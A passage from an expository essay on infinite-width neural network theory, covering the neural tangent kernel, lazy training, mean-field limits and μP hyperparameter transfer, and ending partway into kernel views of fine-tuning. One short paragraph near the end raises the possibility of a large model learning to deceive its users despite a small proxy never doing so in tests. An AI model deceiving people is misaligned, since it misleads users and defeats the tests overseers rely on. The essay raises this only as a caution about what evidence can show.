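This changes the neuron's term in the output at the rate $(y-f)/m$. The random sign drops out because $a_r^2=1$, so these changes all move the output in the same direction, whereas the starting terms mostly cancelled. About half the neurons are active, so together they give $df/dt\approx\tfrac12(y-f)$, and the output converges to $y$. In total, each active neuron's weights move a distance of about $2|y-f_0|/\sqrt m$.

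With 10,000 neurons and a starting error of 1, each active neuron's weights move by 0.02, which changes its term in the output by 0.0002. About 5,000 of these changes add up to 1, which corrects the error. With a million neurons, each active neuron's weights would move by only 0.002, so the network would learn its example with very little change to any neuron.

Because the moves are so small, the output is nearly a linear function of the parameters. A ReLU neuron departs from linearity only if it switches on or off, and a move of 0.02 can switch only those neurons whose weighted sum was within 0.02 of zero. That is less than 2 percent of them, and the share shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$. For a smooth nonlinear function, the error from ignoring its curvature is about $m^{-3/2}$ per neuron, or $1/\sqrt m$ in total. In a very wide network, therefore,

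$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point. This is the *kernel regime*, also called lazy training.

The linear approximation depends on how the network's output is scaled as well as on its width. In *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020) write the factor in front of the sum over neurons as $\alpha/m$, where $m$ is the width, and show that the approximation needs $\alpha$ to grow like $\sqrt m$. If $\alpha$ stays fixed, each neuron has to move by an amount of order 1 to change the output, and the network can leave the linear regime however wide it is. The mean-field limits and μP come from scalings that allow this.

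### The neural tangent kernel

With more than one training example, a change that improves the output on one input also alters the outputs on others. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures how much:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the outputs $f_i$ on the training inputs obey

$$\frac{df_i}{dt}=\sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,(y_j-f_j).$$

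In Du and colleagues' network, $K(x,x')$ is $x\cdot x'$ multiplied by the fraction of neurons that are on for both inputs. As the width grows, this fraction tends to $(\pi-\omega)/2\pi$, where $\omega$ is the angle between the inputs. The kernel value is therefore $\tfrac12$ for an input with itself, $\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac16$ for two inputs 60 degrees apart, and zero for two inputs at right angles. When two inputs are at right angles, training on one has no immediate effect on the network's output for the other.

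The equation for $df_i/dt$ is exact at every width, but it's hard to solve because $K$ depends on the parameters, which keep changing. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that this difficulty disappears at infinite width for fully connected networks of any depth, with each layer's sums scaled by one over the square root of its width. As the widths go to infinity, the kernel at the random starting point converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting parameters. The kernel then stays equal to that function throughout training.

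The proof sends the widths to infinity one layer after another. It also assumes gradient flow for a bounded time and a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes the ReLU. Later theorists removed several of these restrictions and extended the result to nearly all architectures in use.

When $K$ is constant, the equation is linear and has an exact solution. Let $k(x)$ be the list of kernel values between a new input $x$ and the training inputs, and let $\mathbf K$ be the table of kernel values among the training inputs. After unlimited training, the output is

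$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+k(x)^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where $y$ lists the targets and $f_0(X)$ lists the starting outputs on the training inputs. If we average over random starts, the $f_0$ terms vanish and ordinary kernel regression remains.

For example, if two training inputs are 60 degrees apart and have targets 1 and 0, the table $\mathbf K$ has $\tfrac12$ on its diagonal and $\tfrac16$ elsewhere, and $\mathbf K^{-1}y=(2.25,-0.75)$. A new input halfway between them has a kernel value of 0.361 with each, so the prediction is $0.361\times(2.25-0.75)\approx0.54$. This calculation gives the average output of infinitely many trained networks of infinite width without training any of them.

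### Simple functions first

The solution also gives the order in which a network learns. In the example, the sum of the two errors shrinks as $e^{-2t/3}$ and their difference as $e^{-t/3}$, so the network learns what the neighbouring inputs have in common twice as fast as it learns what distinguishes them. In general, each eigenvector of $\mathbf K$ is a pattern of outputs across the training set, and the network learns it at a rate equal to its eigenvalue.

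Jacot and colleagues calculated the kernel's largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate the limit. The first was 0.0457, for a pattern that is nearly constant across all the digits. The next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078. The network therefore learns the overall average about 40 times faster than anything that separates one digit from another. For many common kernels, the small eigenvalues belong to rapidly varying functions, which often represent noise. This is a reason to stop training before the network fits those functions.

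They also tested the prediction on finite networks by training them to learn only the second pattern. At width 10,000 the outputs moved almost straight towards the target at nearly the predicted rate, and at width 100 they strayed further from a straight path. The narrower networks also seemed to learn faster, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

This account of simplicity is probably the theory's best explanation of a behavior seen in practice. As with Saxe and colleagues' deep linear networks, the conclusion seems to hold in more cases than the proof covers. But the kernel at initialization determines which functions count as simple, and training may change the kernel.

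### Proofs that gradient descent succeeds

The kernel regime also explained why gradient descent regularly drives a neural network's training error to zero, even when the labels are random, although the loss can have many poor local minima. Du and colleagues proved that this must happen in a wide enough two-layer network, provided that no two training inputs are parallel. Unlike an existence theorem, their result applies to the network that gradient descent reaches.

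Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width table $\mathbf K$ for $n$ training examples. The proof compares two distances. If no neuron's weights have moved further than about $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$, few neurons have switched on or off, and the smallest eigenvalue of the current table is still above $\lambda_0/2$. Here $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. As long as that eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$, the error shrinks exponentially, so the weights stop moving after a distance of at most

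$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\|y-f_0(X)\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}.$$

If this second distance is smaller than the first, the weights can never move far enough to spoil the argument. Solving for the width gives a requirement of order

$$m\gtrsim\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}.$$

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $n^6$ is about $1.6\times10^{28}$. In this setting $\lambda_0$ cannot exceed $\tfrac12$, so with a failure probability of 10 percent, the other factors raise the requirement to at least $2.5\times10^{32}$ neurons, multiplied by an unstated constant.

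However, the theorem shows that this width is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Du and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random points with random labels, for which $n^6$ alone is $10^{18}$. Their networks were far narrower than that, but the wider ones among them still converged faster, and their neurons moved less and switched less often, as the theory predicts. Du and colleagues used only simple probability bounds and expected better ones to reduce the required width.

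Later work reduced the required width. Zhang, Martens and Grosse needed a width of order $n^4$ for natural gradient descent, which accounts for the network's local geometry. For CIFAR-10 that is still about $6\times10^{18}$ before other factors. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) reports that Bowman and Montúfar lowered the requirement to roughly $n$ by covering training only up to a stopping time. For CIFAR-10 that is about 50,000 neurons, which is feasible, but the bound still contains unspecified constants and its dependence on depth can be exponential.

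Other theorems also require much wider layers as depth grows. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves that a ReLU network's kernel at initialization is close to its infinite-width limit if every layer has a width of order $L^6/\epsilon^4$, up to a logarithmic factor. Here $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance as a fraction of the kernel's largest value. With ten hidden layers and a tolerance of 1 percent, this is about $10^{14}$ neurons per layer.

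The limit also depends on how depth and width grow, much as Norton's capsules and ellipsoids have different limits. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, note that the kernel remains highly random if depth is large relative to width. If instead the width goes to infinity first and the depth afterwards, predictions on new inputs stop depending on the data. St-Arnaud et al. avoid this by making the depth and the training time depend on the size of the dataset.

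None of these convergence theorems by itself implies that the network will do well on new data, since Du and colleagues' proof also applies to random labels. Lai and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide two-layer network has nearly the same test error as its kernel. Whether that error is low depends on the kernel and the task.

### Finite networks against their kernels

If an ordinary network were in the kernel regime, replacing it with its kernel would hardly change its accuracy. To test this, Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the exact infinite-width kernel of a convolutional network, the standard type for images. Their best kernel classified 77 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. That was ten points better than any previous fixed kernel but about six points worse than the corresponding finite network, even though the finite network was trained without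 data augmentation and other practical aids.

Another approach is to replace a finite network with its linear approximation at its random initial weights. In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) trained two well-known image classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet, and their linear versions, both at normal width and with layers up to 60 times wider. Chizat and colleagues had instead multiplied a network's output by a scaling factor. When the factor is large enough, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so a network of ordinary width can also be lazy.

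The table gives test accuracies in percent, all as Samarin and colleagues report them. AlexNet's task was to distinguish ten kinds of snake.

| Network | Data | Ordinary training | Kernel or linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21-layer convolutional network (Arora and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 75.6 | 64.1 |
| The same with global average pooling | CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 77.1 |
| Widened VGG-11 (Chizat and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 61.7 |
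| Widened ResNet-18 (Chizat and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 91.0 | 56.7 |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | Handwritten digits | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet | Snakes | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | Snakes | 57.0 | 39.2 |

On handwritten digits, widening LeNet nearly closes the gap, as the theory predicts. But at normal width, its linear version does only about as well as logistic regression on the raw pixels, which has no hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the gap is still 13 points at 60 times the normal width. Of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the two most accurate, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, have the largest gaps. The studies used different methods, which makes comparisons between them less reliable, and Samarin and colleagues ran each network only once.

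Many of the linear versions also failed to fit their training data. LeNet's reached only 42.9 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-10. One reason is that 50,000 images with ten outputs each give 500,000 equations, while a normal LeNet has about 60,000 parameters. Even in wider networks, the gradients for different images were so similar that gradient descent made little progress in many directions. Some of the gap therefore comes from failing to fit the training set rather than from generalizing poorly.

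Other comparisons favour the kernel. In 2019, Lee and colleagues found that networks trained on at most 256 examples closely tracked their linear versions. A wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 also tracked its linear version well, but the researchers stopped training while its training accuracy was still below about 80 percent, and a gap between the two seemed to be opening near the end. In a larger study in 2020, kernels often beat finite fully connected networks but usually lost to convolutional ones.

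### Expected benefits at practical widths

Kernel regression is much easier to analyze than a neural network, and several groups used it to design algorithms for real networks. Wenger and colleagues tested three of the expected benefits.

One was faster training, because in the kernel regime the squared loss is a quadratic bowl, for which natural gradient descent works very well. Zhang, Martens and Grosse had proved fast convergence if the kernel table has no zero eigenvalues and the network's gradients change little within a certain distance of the starting point. Wenger and colleagues found that networks of modest width met the eigenvalue condition, but no network they tested met the gradient condition, not even a two-layer network with up to ten million neurons and only 16 training points. The theoretical bound on the change in gradients falls as $m^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times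 as many neurons. For a practical image network trained on 400 pictures, the measured change was many orders of magnitude too large.

These conditions are sufficient for fast convergence but may not be necessary. Natural gradient descent could therefore still train these networks quickly, even though the test shows that the proof does not apply to them.

The test of uncertainty estimates is more damaging because it measured performance directly. In a contextual bandit problem, a program repeatedly sees a situation, chooses an action, and learns the reward for that action alone. A common strategy is to choose the action with the highest value of

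$$\text{predicted reward}+\gamma\times\text{uncertainty},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means more exploration. Zhou, Li and Gu used NTK theory to derive a value of $\gamma$ with a near-optimal guarantee. In Wenger and colleagues' experiments on six standard datasets, that value grew so large that the program did almost nothing but explore. It came second to last in the overall ranking, ahead of only random choice, and making the network ten times wider did not help. A constant $\gamma$ of 0.01 did best. Zhou, Li and Gu had themselves used a constant in their experiments in place of their theoretical value.

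The formula that failed is guaranteed only for enormously wide networks. The better strategies still estimated uncertainty from the finite network's own kernel, so the failure does not count against every use of the NTK.

The remaining benefit was less forgetting. Networks that learn a series of tasks often get worse at the earlier ones, and Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that wider networks forget less. A natural explanation is that wide networks are lazy, meaning that their weights barely change when they learn a new task. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this for a two-layer network that learned nine rotated versions of the handwritten digits. In practical image networks, width reduced forgetting only when training on each task was short, at five passes through the data, and it did so because the wider networks had learned less to begin with. After fifty passes, width no longer helped,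 and the weights had moved a long way even in the widest networks.

### Fixed features and weak optimizers

The usual explanation for these failures is that a network in the kernel regime does not learn features. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which are fixed by the random starting weights. Training can adjust only the coefficients in that sum. Yang and Hu gave an example with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network learns to represent words. In the infinite-width NTK limit of a network with one hidden layer, the embeddings stayed random and scored close to zero on a test of word analogies. Under μP they scored much better.

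*Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) disputes this explanation. An infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature the network could have learned, so the last layer only needs to give the useful ones more weight. Sernau proves that any change to the features has an equivalent change to the last layer, and blames weak optimizers instead. Standard NTK constructions imitate plain stochastic gradient descent, but most developers use Adam. Adam adapts the step size for each parameter and averages recent gradients.

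Sernau tested this on a small six-layer transformer trained on web text, with different models in place of the feed-forward layers. A standard kernel did worse than ordinary layers whose features Sernau had frozen at their random values. Since neither learns features, feature learning can't explain that difference. A new kernel, which imitates Adam, closely matched the frozen layers.

This is reasonable evidence that the optimizer matters, and it fits with the poor training accuracy of Samarin and colleagues' linear models. But it does not account for the whole gap. Sernau left it to future work to show that the new kernel can match ordinary layers that learn their features. The kernel in these tests also leaves out the gradients of the earlier layers, on the grounds that those layers are effectively frozen in the NTK limit. In the two-layer derivation above, however, the output weights were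 fixed and the first layer did all the learning, so freezing that layer gives a different kernel.

The theorem that the last layer can replace feature learning has the same weakness as other existence theorems. A useful feature may be present among the random ones but so rare that it contributes almost nothing to the kernel. Kernel regression then learns that feature very slowly, or fits the training data with more common features that generalize worse. Slow optimization doesn't seem to explain why Arora and colleagues' kernels fell 6 to 11 points short, since kernel regression solves for its final prediction exactly. An Adam-like method might find a different solution that fits the data equally well, but apparently nobody has shown that this would close the gap.

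St-Arnaud and colleagues defend the kernel regime differently, by arguing that it involves a kind of feature learning. Each neuron's change vanishes as the width grows, but the change in the whole layer need not, because there are more neurons. They prove that in a network with more than one hidden layer, training changes the inner product between two inputs' representations in the last hidden layer, even at infinite width. When they trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text, the last hidden layer's total change had a length of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000.

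Their point about the total is correct, and Jacot and colleagues had already made it. But the change is small in relative terms. Under the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, if each neuron's activation is of order 1, the inner product between two representations is initially of order $m$ and changes by an amount of order 1. The similarities between the layer's representations of different inputs therefore stay essentially fixed, and the embeddings are still of little use for a new task. The experiment also doesn't test the limit cleanly, because the largest change in any single neuron rose from 0.096 to 0.138 as the width tripled, when it should have fallen.

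### What remains useful

The theory led many statisticians back to kernel regression. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the results, which include precise formulas for how test error falls with more data. These results advance the understanding of kernels, but Li and colleagues attribute the superiority of neural networks to feature learning, which fixed-kernel theory cannot address, so they propose models with adaptive features. The NTK also predicts the scaling laws of finite networks poorly.

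Simon and colleagues, who include Jacot, treat kernel regression as one of several solvable settings that build intuition, and compare these settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. That seems about right. The kernel regime gives a complete example of how gradient descent can fit arbitrary labels and still favour simple functions. It doesn't justify assuming that a particular trained model has kept the features it had at random initialization, and for standard image classifiers the evidence is strongly against that.

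Researchers can also use the kernel without assuming that it stays constant, by computing it from a finite network's gradients at any point in training and seeing how it has changed. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the NTK as a diagnostic tool, with applications to transfer learning and the search for better architectures. A kernel measured after pretraining reflects the features the network has learned, so a linear approximation around that point may work much better than one around a random initialization. Kernel models of fine-tuning are based on this idea.

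## Width limits in which features are learned

Dividing the sum over $m$ neurons by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$, and raising the learning rate to match, gives an infinite-width limit in which the hidden layer still changes during training, unlike in the kernel regime. This limit led to μP, a rule for carrying training settings from small models to large ones. μP is probably the clearest practical success of infinite-width theory.

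### Averages of neurons

Take the two-layer network from the kernel calculation, with its output signs $a_r$ fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and change only the factor in front:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r\cdot x).$$

The randomly signed terms now cancel almost completely. With 10,000 neurons the starting output is about 0.007, and it tends to zero as the width grows. Typical activations have to change by an amount of order 1 to bring this average to a target of 1, whereas changes of 0.02 were enough under the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling.

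The gradient for each neuron is proportional to $1/m$, so theorists multiply the learning rate by $m$. Each active neuron then follows

$$\frac{dw_r}{dt}=a_r\,(y-f)\,x,$$

which does not contain the width at all. The output starts towards its target at the same rate as in the kernel regime, but each neuron moves about $\sqrt m$ times as far. That is far enough for many neurons to switch on or off, so a linear approximation around the starting weights no longer works.

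Four groups worked out this limit around 2018: Chizat and Bach; Sirignano and Spiliopoulos; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; and Mei, Montanari and Nguyen. Each neuron responds to the output error, which depends on the other neurons only through their average. As the width grows, that average stops being random, and the distribution of the neurons' weights follows a deterministic path. Physicists call this kind of approximation a mean-field theory, because it replaces the interactions among many objects with one average field.

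For a few years the theory covered only two-layer networks. LawrenceC, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, traces the extension to deeper networks to a separate line of work at Google Brain, also called mean-field theory. There, Poole et al. and Schoenholz et al. had studied how signals pass through a deep random network before training. At infinite width the weighted sums entering each layer are Gaussian, so one can calculate their covariances layer by layer. Greg Yang, who had worked with Schoenholz, extended these calculations to entire training runs.

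### Sorting the limits

Yang's *Tensor Programs* method writes a training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications, coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinear functions, and averages. In a very wide network, the coordinates of each activation vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, and fixed rules give the distribution after each operation. The difficulty is that training uses each weight matrix $W$ in the forward pass and its transpose to compute gradients, so after one update the activations depend on $W$. Multiplying them by $W$ then no longer gives a Gaussian, and the rules include a correction for this.

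Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, used the method to classify the possible limits. They wrote each layer's weights as $W=m^{-a}w$, initialized the entries of $w$ with standard deviation $m^{-b}$, and set the learning rate to $\eta\,m^{-c}$, where $a$ and $b$ may differ between layers. Some choices of exponents make the activations or outputs blow up as the width grows, and others give a limit in which training doesn't change the network's output. For all the remaining choices, the exponents determine a number $r\ge0$ such that training changes each activation in the last hidden layer by an amount of order $m^{-r}$. The limit learns features if $r=0$ and is in the kernel regime if $r>0$, with no intermediate case. The NTK scaling has $r=\tfrac12$.

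The proof assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, a number of training steps that stays fixed as the width grows, and either tanh or a smooth approximation of the ReLU as the nonlinearity. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam. For these optimizers, the alternative to feature learning is a nonlinear counterpart of the kernel regime, in which pretraining is still useless. Yang and Hu's criterion divides the inner product of two representations by the width, so the total change in a lazy layer, which St-Arnaud and colleagues emphasize, does not affect the classification.

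The default settings of common software fall on the kernel side. In the limit, the output blows up unless the learning rate shrinks like $1/m$, and at that rate the features stay fixed. Real networks trained with these settings do learn features. Yang and Hu stress that this does not contradict the theorem, which describes only the limit. It would be wrong to conclude from the theorem that a real network's features stay fixed.

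### Word embeddings in the two limits

Yang and Hu tested the difference on word2vec, an early method for learning word embeddings. A network with one hidden layer learns to predict a word from the average of the words around it, and the hidden layer's response to a word is that word's embedding. Good embeddings support analogies, so the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" plus the vector for "queen" should be closest to the vector for "king".

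With the random embeddings of the kernel limit, each answer is effectively a random pick from the vocabulary. The smaller dataset has 71,291 words, so the answer is right about once in 71,000 questions. Yang and Hu derived this score from their theorem and did not measure it. The feature-learning limit got 43.3 percent of the questions right, and finite networks approached that figure as they widened, with 41.6 percent at width 256 and 42.6 percent at width 1,024. On a larger dataset, the limit scored 56.5 percent, compared with 54.2 percent at width 256 and 55.7 percent at width 1,024.

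They could run the infinite network because they left out the nonlinear function. They proved that an infinitely wide linear network of this kind behaves exactly like a finite one with specially chosen starting weights and a width equal to the number of inputs plus the number of outputs, here 142,582. With nonlinear functions, the calculation soon becomes infeasible. Even when the function is a polynomial, the degree of the expressions grows exponentially with the number of training steps, so the nonlinear comparisons covered only a few steps.

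The kernel limit also did badly in a test where it could have done well. The task was to tell five handwritten characters apart after seeing one example of each, and the network kept its trained output layer. The kernel limit of the linear network scored about 42 percent, where guessing gives 20, and the feature-learning limit did much better. These experiments are strong evidence against the kernel limit as a model of pretraining, but much weaker evidence that the feature-learning limit describes a transformer.

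### The μP rules for one hidden layer

Many choices of exponents give $r=0$, but most of them leave some layers at their starting values. Yang and Hu proved that only μP and equivalent ways of writing it let every layer change as much as it can without anything diverging.

A linear network with one input and one output is enough to derive the rule, as Yang, Hu, Babuschkin and colleagues (2022) show in *Tensor Programs V*. Let $f(x)=\sum_i v_iu_i\,x$, with $m$ hidden neurons, input weights $u_i$ and output weights $v_i$. One gradient step adds $\eta_u s\,v_i$ to each $u_i$ and $\eta_v s\,u_i$ to each $v_i$, where $s$ is a number of order 1 that depends on the example and the error. The new output is

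$$\Big(\sum_i u_iv_i+\eta_v s\sum_i u_i^2+\eta_u s\sum_i v_i^2+\eta_u\eta_v s^2\sum_i u_iv_i\Big)x.$$

No shared learning rate works for both layers under the standard settings, where $u_i$ has variance 1 and $v_i$ has variance $1/m$. With 10,000 neurons and a learning rate of 1, the term with $\sum u_i^2$ is about 10,000, so a single step changes the output from about 1 to about 10,000. Lowering the learning rate to 1/10,000 prevents this, but it also shrinks the term with $\sum v_i^2$ to 0.0001, so the input weights hardly change.

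We can find settings that do by requiring the activations, and therefore each $u_i$, to be of order 1. After some training the output weights line up with the activations, so the $m$ terms of the output add up instead of cancelling. Each $v_i$, and each change in it, must therefore be of order $1/m$, which gives $\eta_v=1/m$. The change in $u_i$ is $\eta_u s\,v_i$, which is of order 1 if $\eta_u=m$. With these values both troublesome terms are of order 1 at every width. Substituting $v_i=a_i/m$ gives back the average of neurons from mean-field theory.

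Deeper networks also have square matrices between hidden layers. Their random starting entries can be as large as $1/\sqrt m$ because the terms they produce mostly cancel, but the changes in those entries line up with the layer's inputs, so they must be of order $1/m$. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so we can set its learning rates to the size of the changes we want. The table shows how each quantity scales with width and omits the constants that developers still have to tune.

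| Weights | Starting size | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1$ | $m$ | $1$ |
| Hidden | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1$ | $1/m$ |
| Output | $1/m$ | $1/m$ | $1/m$ |

In a transformer, μP also divides the attention scores $q\cdot k$ by the dimension $d$ of the queries and keys, instead of the usual $\sqrt d$. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ is right for unrelated vectors, but training correlates queries with keys.

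Mistakes are easy to make when changing so many settings in a large codebase, so *Tensor Programs V* recommends a *coordinate check*. The developer trains networks of several widths for a few steps, measures how much a typical coordinate of each activation vector has changed, and plots this against width. If the scaling is correct, the lines are flat. In a transformer with standard settings, the outputs and attention scores grew with width after four steps of Adam, but the changes in the word embeddings did not. Under μP, all three lines were flat. The check takes almost no compute, but it covers only the start of training.

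### Tuning a large model through a small one

Developers must choose *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, before training, and they usually find good values by trying many. This takes too much compute for the largest models. *Tensor Programs V* proposes tuning a narrow *proxy* model under μP and copying its hyperparameters to the wide model. In image classifiers with two hidden layers, the best learning rate under standard settings shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

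The fairest comparison used a translation model with 40 million parameters. The same amount of computation covered tests of five settings on the model itself or 64 on a proxy with 4 million parameters. Over 25 repetitions of the search, settings chosen on the proxy gave the full model a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 35.00 for direct tuning. Tuning on the proxy was also more reliable, with a 25th percentile of 35.27 against 33.62. Training diverged when the full model used the small model's settings without μP.

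They then tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The proxy had the same depth but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, which left it with about 40 million parameters. They trained it 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion, and 101 of these runs diverged. The full model trained on 300 billion tokens. Since the cost of training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the search cost

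$$\frac{40\text{ million}\times(350\times4+117\times16)\text{ billion}}{6.7\text{ billion}\times300\text{ billion}}\approx0.07$$

of the final training run. The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, while a model retrained with the original GPT-3 settings reached 2.03. On most tasks it was about as good as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from μP. The retrained baseline used a different form of attention by mistake. The tuned model also had a different learning-rate schedule, and it needed 32-bit arithmetic because it kept diverging in the 16-bit arithmetic that the baseline used. The copied settings worked well, but nobody tuned the full model directly to check whether other settings would work better.

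Hyperparameters also transfer from large models to small ones. Another language model, with 6 billion parameters and standard settings, repeatedly diverged midway through training. The researchers translated its hyperparameters to a model with 100 million parameters, reproduced the problem there, and solved it by retuning the small model.

The theory covers only transfer across width. Transfer across depth, batch size, text length and training time is an empirical finding, and generally held only above certain minimum sizes. Transfer across depth was the least reliable, and failed for transformers that apply layer normalization after each block's addition instead of before the block. Settings used mainly to prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not transfer well, because the right amount depends on how much data there is.

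### Other explanations for transfer

The derivation of μP assumes that changes in the weights line up fully with the activations they multiply, and that the number of training steps is small compared with the width. Yet one proxy model, for the language model BERT, was 256 neurons wide and trained for 100,000 steps. Successful transfer in such runs therefore does not confirm the derivation's explanation of why transfer works.

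*Tensor Programs V* argues that μP should be the only scaling that allows transfer across width. Everett and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* by training tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They found that all four scalings they tried could allow transfer if each layer had a suitable learning rate. Standard starting weights with the paper's new per-layer learning rates outperformed μP.

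The linear network above shows why μP's derivation excludes this option. If $v_i$ starts at the standard size $1/\sqrt m$, then moving $u_i$ by order 1 requires $\eta_u=\sqrt m$, and the term $\eta_u s\sum v_i^2$ grows like $\sqrt m$. That growth occurs only if the changes in the activations align with the initial output weights, so the standard initialization is harmless when they align less. Everett and colleagues concluded that earlier assumptions about alignment would often have ruled out the best scaling.

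Kosson and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*, found that μP's alignment assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training in settings such as language models. After that, they attribute the stability across widths mainly to weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at every step. A rough calculation shows how this can work. Suppose each update has length $\eta c$ and is roughly perpendicular to the weights $W$. It adds $\eta^2c^2$ to their squared length, while decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|W\|^2$. When the two balance,

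$$\frac{\eta c}{\|W\|}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

The relative size of each update now depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$. If developers hold this product fixed while μP lowers $\eta$ for wider models, narrow and wide models change at the same relative rate. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly makes the start of training gentler, and they could largely replace it with a modified warmup, the early phase in which the learning rate rises from a low value. Weight decay may therefore be much of the reason that the learning rate transfers, even though weight decay itself did not transfer well in the earlier experiments.

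Scaling depth requires a separate rule. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, and an earlier proposal multiplied these outputs by $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. *Don't Be Lazy* (Dey et al., 2025) showed that individual layers can then stay close to their linear approximations even though the network as a whole learns features. The paper's rule, CompleteP, uses $1/L$ instead. With CompleteP, learning rates transferred across depth, and training took 12 to 34 percent less computation than with the best earlier method.

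### What the infinite limit contributed

μP uses very little of the infinite network. A toy problem in *Tensor Programs V* shows how little is necessary. Suppose we want to choose $c$ so that $c(x_1+\dots+x_m)$, a multiple of a sum of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, has a typical size of 1. For $m=100$ the best $c$ is 0.1, but with $m=10{,}000$ the same $c$ gives a typical size of 10. If we write $c=\alpha/\sqrt m$, the best $\alpha$ is 1 in both cases, and we can find it on the small problem. The calculation needs the rate at which the sum grows, and no infinite sum has to exist. In Norton's terms, μP keeps the approximation and can discard the idealization. Developers can also test it cheaply on small models, so it remains usable even if its original explanation is partly wrong.

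The proxy must be wide enough that its best learning rate is close to the large model's, but narrow enough that more width would still lower its loss, or there would be no reason to train the large model. Experiments show that such widths exist. *Tensor Programs V* leaves open why the best hyperparameters converge so much faster, as width grows, than the function the network learns.

The term "feature learning" can suggest more to a safety researcher than the theorem establishes. Yang and Hu say a scaling allows feature learning if, for some sequence of training data, some number of steps and some input, the activations change by an amount that does not vanish as width grows. A network that learns grammar and one that learns to deceive its users both satisfy this. The μP rules depend on the layer shapes and the optimizer but not on the training data, so they can't be used to predict which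 features a model will learn. The infinite limit does depend on the data, but nobody can compute it for a realistic nonlinear network over a full training run.

Transfer of the learning rate does not mean that behaviour transfers. The experiments matched hyperparameters by training loss, and the method is useful because the large model computes a different function from its proxy. A small model can help explain why a large one's activations blow up. But if a proxy with 40 million parameters never deceives anyone in tests, that is little evidence about whether the 6.7-billion-parameter model tuned with it will deceive people.

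## Linear approximations of fine-tuning, and subliminal learning

The kernel regime poorly describes image classifiers trained from random weights. But alignment researchers mostly study *fine-tuning*, which continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. A pretrained model already gives sensible outputs, so its weights may not have to change much, and a linear approximation around them might stay accurate even though one around random weights does not.

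### Short moves from a good start

Suppose moving the weights a distance $s$ in some direction changes an output by $10s+10s^2$. A linear approximation keeps only the first term. If the output has to change by about 1, $s$ is about 0.1, and the neglected term is 10 percent as large as the first. If the output has to change by only 0.1, the ratio falls to 1 percent.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, turned this intuition into a theorem about fine-tuning with a prompt. For example, the prompt may add "It was" and a blank to a film review, and the model classifies the review by filling the blank with "great" or "terrible". They proved that fine-tuning approaches the kernel regime as the network gets wider, provided its outputs stay bounded, fine-tuning can still change them, and an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve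 the task perfectly.

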